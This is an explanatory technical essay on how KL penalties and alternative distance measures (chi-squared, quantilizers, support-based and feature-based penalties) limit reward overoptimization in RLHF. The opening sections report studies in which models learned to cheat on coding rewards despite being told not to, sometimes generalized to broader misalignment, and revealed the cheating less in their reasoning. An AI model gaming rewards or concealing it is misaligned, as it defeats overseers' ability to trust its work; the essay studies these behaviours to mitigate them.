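Emergent misalignment can also begin with RL, if a model learns to exploit a flawed reward and this generalizes to other misbehavior. A KL penalty might help, since Monteiro Paes and colleagues associate smaller penalties with more reward hacking. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tested this in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using programming problems that a model could pass by cheating. They told four open models about the loopholes, asked the models not to exploit them, and trained them with the KL coefficient β set to 0, 0.005 or 0.02.

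All four learned to cheat at most values of β, which is unsurprising because those penalties are so weak. By the formula for the optimal policy, a reward difference of 1 at β = 0.02 multiplies a response's weight by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The cheating sometimes led to broader misalignment, but not consistently, and the penalty had no clear effect on that misalignment. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the overall misalignment score was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% at β = 0.02.

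In follow-up experiments, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models trained with a KL penalty still learned to cheat but revealed it less often in their written reasoning. Broader misalignment was about three times as common in models whose reasoning did reveal the cheating.

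## Other ways to measure the distance

A stronger KL penalty might have made those models cheat less, but it would also have slowed the rest of their learning. Some researchers have therefore kept a penalty but changed the distance it measures.

KL depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so even a billionfold increase adds little to it. The table compares five other measures, which treat the ratio differently, on two changes from earlier sections: the extreme exploit's probability rising from 10^−12 to 0.001, and the model going from a thousand greetings to one.

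| Measure | Rare exploit | Single greeting |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Forward KL | 0.001 | infinite |
| KL | 0.02 | 6.9 |
| Chi-squared | 1,000,000 | 999 |
| Largest probability ratio | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |

The harmless change of greeting is far larger than the exploit under total variation and KL in either direction, but smaller under chi-squared divergence and the largest probability ratio.

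Each measure also limits how much a different kind of loss can change on average. The average of a loss between 0 and 1 can't rise by more than the total variation. If no response has become more than M times as likely, the average of a loss that is never negative can't rise to more than M times its original value. Chi-squared lies between these two and limits the change in the average of any quantity with a finite variance.

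### Why chi-squared holds under heavy tails

Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. The gain in average reward is

E_π(r) − μ = Σ_y π_ref(y) · ( π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 ) · ( r(y) − μ ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which Laidlaw and colleagues used for their guarantee on occupancy measures, this is at most the root mean square of the first bracket times that of the second. The first is √χ² and the second is σ, so

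E_π(r) − μ ≤ σ · √χ².

This inequality holds however heavy the reward's tail is, as long as σ is finite. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, σ was 0.87, and two exploits each raised the average reward by 15. Any policy with that gain must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. The exploit with a threshold of 10,000 has a divergence of 1 million, and the one with a threshold of 1 million has a divergence of 100 million. The second exploit looks safer by KL, which is 0.0003 nats compared with 0.02 for the first, even though its chi-squared divergence is 100 times larger.

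If the reward has a heavy enough tail, even a small chi-squared divergence can allow a large increase in average reward. Suppose that under the reference policy the reward exceeds t with probability t^−1.5 for t ≥ 1, which gives an average of 3 but an infinite variance. Responses scoring above 100 million then have a probability of 10^−12. Raising that probability to 10^−7 adds about 30 to the average reward, with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.01. A limit on the largest ratio of new to reference probability would still bound the average reward here, because it requires only that the average under the reference policy be finite.

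### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, built a chi-squared penalty into DPO. Write z for the ratio π/π_ref. Where DPO treats β · log z as a response's reward, the new method, χPO, uses

β · ( z + log z )

and clips the gap between the preferred and rejected responses so that it can't exceed twice the range of the reward. When a response goes from 10 to 20 times its original probability, log z rises by 0.69 and z + log z by 10.69. The preference data therefore have to favour a response much more strongly before χPO will make it that likely.

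The formula comes from maximizing reward minus β · (χ²/2 + KL). With chi-squared alone, the best policy may give some responses zero probability, and the equation linking their reward to their probability then fails. The logarithm in the KL term prevents this, and any positive weight on that term is enough.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy under this penalty makes a response at most about 9 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Under a KL penalty with the same β, the factor can reach 22,000.

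Chi-squared also limits how far a reward model's errors can mislead the policy. Suppose the errors on the reference policy's responses have a root mean square of ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again, the average size of the error on the trained policy's responses is at most

ε · √(1 + χ²).

Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for the difference between two responses' rewards, and use it to work out how much preference data χPO needs. To come within a fixed distance of a target policy's reward, the number of comparisons has to grow in proportion to the target's 1 + χ². If the target always gives a response that the reference gives once in a thousand tries, 1 + χ² is 1,000, so matching it takes roughly a thousand times as much data as matching the reference. χPO's data need to cover only the target, whereas DPO's need to cover every policy that training might choose.

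In the theorem, the required number of comparisons also grows exponentially with the range of the reward, an effect of the standard model of preferences. Developers would have to know the target's chi-squared divergence to set β at its best value, and they usually don't.

An example from the paper illustrates the difference. A prompt has one dependable response, worth 0.5, which the reference policy gives half the time. Two rare responses each have a probability of one in 2,000. One of them is worth 1, and the other is worth nothing, as are all the remaining responses. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the learner has to guess which is the good one.

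Suppose it guesses wrong and β is 0.05. The KL-penalized optimum then gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. The χPO optimum gives that response 0.5% of the time and the dependable one 99%, for an average of 0.50. With β at about 0.14, the KL-penalized optimum would also have avoided most of the damage, giving the dependable response 94% of the time. In this example, the chi-squared term mainly makes the result less sensitive to the choice of β. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to prove that in some cases DPO fails at every value of β.

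Their experiment fits that picture. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline's.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

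At the usual setting, one pass with β = 0.05, the two methods perform equally well within the margin of error. χPO holds up better under long training or a badly chosen β. But at equal β its penalty is always stronger, and its policies also stayed closer to the reference in KL. The experiment doesn't compare the methods at equal KL, so it can't show whether chi-squared is a better measure of harm or just a stronger constraint.

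### What chi-squared costs

χPO's stronger penalty also blocks useful changes. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries and earns a reward of 1 for a right answer. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty is right 96% of the time. Under χPO's penalty it is right only 0.9% of the time, because the penalty restricts rare correct answers just as it restricts rare exploits.

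Chi-squared divergence also grows exponentially with sequence length. KL adds up over tokens, but 1 + χ² multiplies when the tokens are independent. A drift of 0.01 nats per token corresponds to a chi-squared divergence of about 0.02 per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the KL is 10 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about 400 million.

Such numbers are hard to estimate, because a few responses with enormous ratios account for nearly all of the total. The more extreme exploit above appears once in 100,000 of the trained policy's responses. A developer who sampled 1,000 responses would have a 99% chance of missing it, and would then estimate a divergence near zero when the true value is 100 million. Missing the exploit changes a KL estimate by only 0.0003 nats.

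### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent called a quantilizer that limits the largest ratio directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it ranks the actions of a reference distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The reference might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. An agent told to cut cancer rates would then be unlikely to do it by spreading another fatal disease, however high the expected utility, because hardly anyone would try that.

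No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier, so for every cost c that is never negative,

E_π(c) ≤ (1/q) · E_ref(c).

This guarantee doesn't require the designers to know what the cost is, and the quantilizer is the best policy that meets it. If a policy made any action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does, a cost that fell only on that action would break the limit. The quantilizer makes the best use of that limit by raising the probability of the top-ranked actions by the full factor of 1/q, working down the ranking until the probabilities sum to 1.

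A quantilizer with q = 1% has a KL of log 100, or 4.6 nats, and makes no response more than 100 times likelier than it is under the reference. A harm with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference therefore has at most a one-in-10,000 probability under the quantilizer. A KL budget of 4.6 nats alone would allow the same harm 38% of the time, so two policies with equal KL can carry very different guarantees. Best-of-n has a guarantee similar to the quantilizer's, since by the density derived earlier it makes no response more than n times likelier.

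GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But a quantilizer for single responses from a language model is easy to build. It draws 1,000 responses, scores them, and returns one of the best 10 at random.

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when decisions are repeated. If an agent quantilizes each of ten steps at 1%, a particular sequence of actions can become 100^10 (10^20) times more likely than under the reference policy, which leaves almost no protection against a harm that needs all ten steps. Quantilizing whole ten-step plans would limit the increase to a factor of 100, but finding the top 1% of plans is much harder when a task has hundreds of steps.

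The guarantee is also only as good as the reference. If the reference does something harmful 1% of the time, a policy that can multiply the reference's probabilities by up to 100 could do it every time. If the reference is a learned imitator, its errors carry over in the same way. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. The reference's expected cost is then already high, and its expected benefits need not be correspondingly large.

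### Staying where the reward model has data

The reference policy may also be the wrong place to measure from. Gao and colleagues attributed overoptimization mostly to text unlike the reward model's training data, and staying close to the reference avoids such text only indirectly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures distance from that training data instead.

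One approach trains a reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token of the responses in its training data. A token counts as supported if its predicted probability is above 10^−4. Ideally the cutoff would be zero, but a network's predicted probabilities are never exactly zero.

During RL, a separate network called the value model estimates how much reward is still to come at each point in a response. Dai and colleagues train this network with a target of −15 after an unsupported token, which is meant to be below any real value, so the policy learns through PPO to avoid such tokens. Supported tokens carry no penalty, however far they take the policy from the reference. In an idealized version of the algorithm, the policy improves at every step until it reaches the highest proxy reward available using only supported tokens.

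The test of support picks out responses that the proxy reward model judges less accurately. Dai and colleagues collected responses from ordinary PPO training, paired each with one from the original model, and checked whether the proxy agreed with a gold reward model about which was better. It agreed on 76% of pairs when the new response was fully supported and 58% when it wasn't, compared with 50% for guessing. Two repetitions gave 72% and 75% for supported responses, and 62% and 59% for the others.

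They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca against proxies of three sizes. The gold reward fell with most of the alternatives but kept rising with their method, even at KLs well beyond the point where policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty had begun to decline. This result, like Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward model, is evidence that a large KL needn't hurt when the policy stays where the reward is reliable.

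A more realistic test used a reward model trained on an existing preference dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge. Ordinary PPO won 50.8% of comparisons with the original model halfway through training and 46.8% at the end, while the new method won 57.5% and 61.5%. The test had no run with a KL penalty, so it shows an improvement only over unpenalized training.

A token-by-token test can't detect a bad response made of ordinary words, because each token may be plausible after the ones before it even if the whole response is something the training data never contained. The test may also put a correct but unusual name below the cutoff. The method doesn't fix the proxy's errors on supported pairs, roughly a quarter of which it scored wrongly. Dai and colleagues also warn that the reward model may be unreliable on every response to an unfamiliar prompt.

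### Relabelling the responses

KL, chi-squared and total variation share a deeper limit, which follows from their common form. As Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, set out in a table of divergences, each is defined by a function f of the probability ratio:

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) · f( π(y)/π_ref(y) ).

Choosing t · log t for f(t) gives KL, (t − 1)² gives chi-squared, |t − 1|/2 gives total variation, and −log t gives forward KL.

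Reassigning each pair of probabilities to a different response only reorders the terms in the sum, so its value doesn't change. The largest ratio doesn't change either. No measure of this kind depends on what the responses mean.

In the earlier examples, settling on one of 20 greetings and replacing the right drug with wrong ones had the same KL of 3.0 nats. In both cases, responses with a total probability of 5% became 20 times as likely and the rest disappeared, so the total variation is 0.95, the chi-squared divergence is 19 and the largest probability ratio is 20. Replacing KL with another function of the probability ratio therefore can't distinguish losing the right drug from losing the other 19 greetings.

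Measuring support in the reward model's data also uses only probabilities, so it would distinguish the two cases only if the data happened to contain one kind of text and not the other.

### Distances that depend on meaning

The Wasserstein distance between two policies takes into account how different their responses are. It requires a rule for measuring the difference between any two responses. The distance is then the smallest average difference over which probability must be moved to turn one policy's distribution into the other's.

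Suppose swapping one greeting for another carries a penalty of 0.01 and swapping the right drug for a wrong one carries a penalty of 1. Both changes move 95% of the probability, so the distance is 0.0095 for the greetings and 0.95 for the drug. If the penalty for each swap is at least as large as the harm it does, the average harm can't exceed the distance. But whoever sets the penalties has to decide in advance which differences matter.

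The distance can also be measured using features that a reward model learns. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to compress each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Training rewards the model for keeping information that predicts people's preferences and penalizes it for keeping anything else.

Miao and colleagues pass many of the reference policy's responses through this model and record the mean m and the covariance matrix Σ of the resulting lists. For a new response with features s, they compute the Mahalanobis distance,

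√( (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m) ),

which measures the gap in each direction relative to the usual spread in that direction. A shift of 1 counts as 10 where the reference's responses typically vary by 0.1, and as 0.5 where they vary by 2. During RL, they subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward.

Developers can also use the distance to detect when the policy is exploiting the reward. If the features of the reference's responses follow a normal distribution, developers can calculate how often each distance should occur. Miao and colleagues flag a response when a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time. With two features, the cutoff would be 3.03. The share of flagged responses measures how badly the policy is exploiting the reward as training proceeds, and developers can stop training if the share rises sharply.

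To check the detector, GPT-4 labelled responses that showed common signs of reward hacking, such as excessive caution or padding. Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets, the labelled responses were consistently outliers, far from the reference policy's responses, while the policy's normal responses stayed close to them. The pattern didn't appear in the features of a standard reward model, so the result depends on how the features were learned, and a developer can't assume that the detector will work with every reward model. The labels also cover only the kinds of hacking that GPT-4 was told to look for.

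The distance compared well with KL as a penalty. The table shows how GPT-4 judged two versions of Llama 2 7B trained with the same compressed reward model, one with the new penalty and one with a KL penalty.

| Test prompts | New penalty wins | Tie | KL penalty wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (Anthropic) | 57.0% | 30.0% | 13.0% |
| General instructions (AlpacaFarm) | 40.6% | 40.8% | 18.6% |
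| Harmlessness (Anthropic) | 30.0% | 45.8% | 24.2% |
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 31.5% | 41.2% | 27.3% |

The gap between the new penalty and the KL penalty was wide for helpfulness and narrow for harmlessness. The pattern was nearly reversed when the new penalty was compared with no penalty, winning 28.2% to 24.2% on helpfulness and 39.2% to 16.3% on harmlessness. The most likely explanation is that both penalties prevented harmful exploits, but the KL penalty also limited useful changes.

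Even with good features, the distance can be misleading. This reward model keeps only what predicts people's preferences, so a statement that the raters couldn't recognize as false may not affect the distance. The distance also can't detect a loss of variety. A policy that gave the same perfectly typical response every time would have a distance of zero, because that response is at the centre of the reference's distribution. An excellent answer of a kind that the reference never gave could look like an outlier.

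### Testing each loss directly

Developers can test for each loss separately instead of choosing a distance. They can rerun old benchmarks to detect forgetting, compare the model's confidence with its accuracy, count distinct solutions, and send it harmful requests. A test of drug knowledge would detect the lost fact, and the greetings would not affect its result.

Direct tests require a list of what might break, prompts to test each item, and a reliable way to grade the answers. They can also need a lot of data. Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points between two models that are right about half the time takes around 5,000 questions per model if each model gets a separate set. To be 95% confident that a harm occurs in fewer than one in a million responses, a developer needs about three million responses with no cases of it, unless a reweighting method like that of Angell and colleagues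 can reduce the number.

KL takes much less work to measure than benchmark performance. The policy already writes responses during training, so the reference model only has to compute the probabilities of the same text. No one has to grade the answers or predict what will go wrong. If two versions of a model have the same benchmark scores but one has a KL of 3 nats and the other 30, the second has changed in many more ways that the benchmarks don't measure. Those changes may be harmless, but developers can rank the prompts by KL and read the answers to the highest-ranked ones first.
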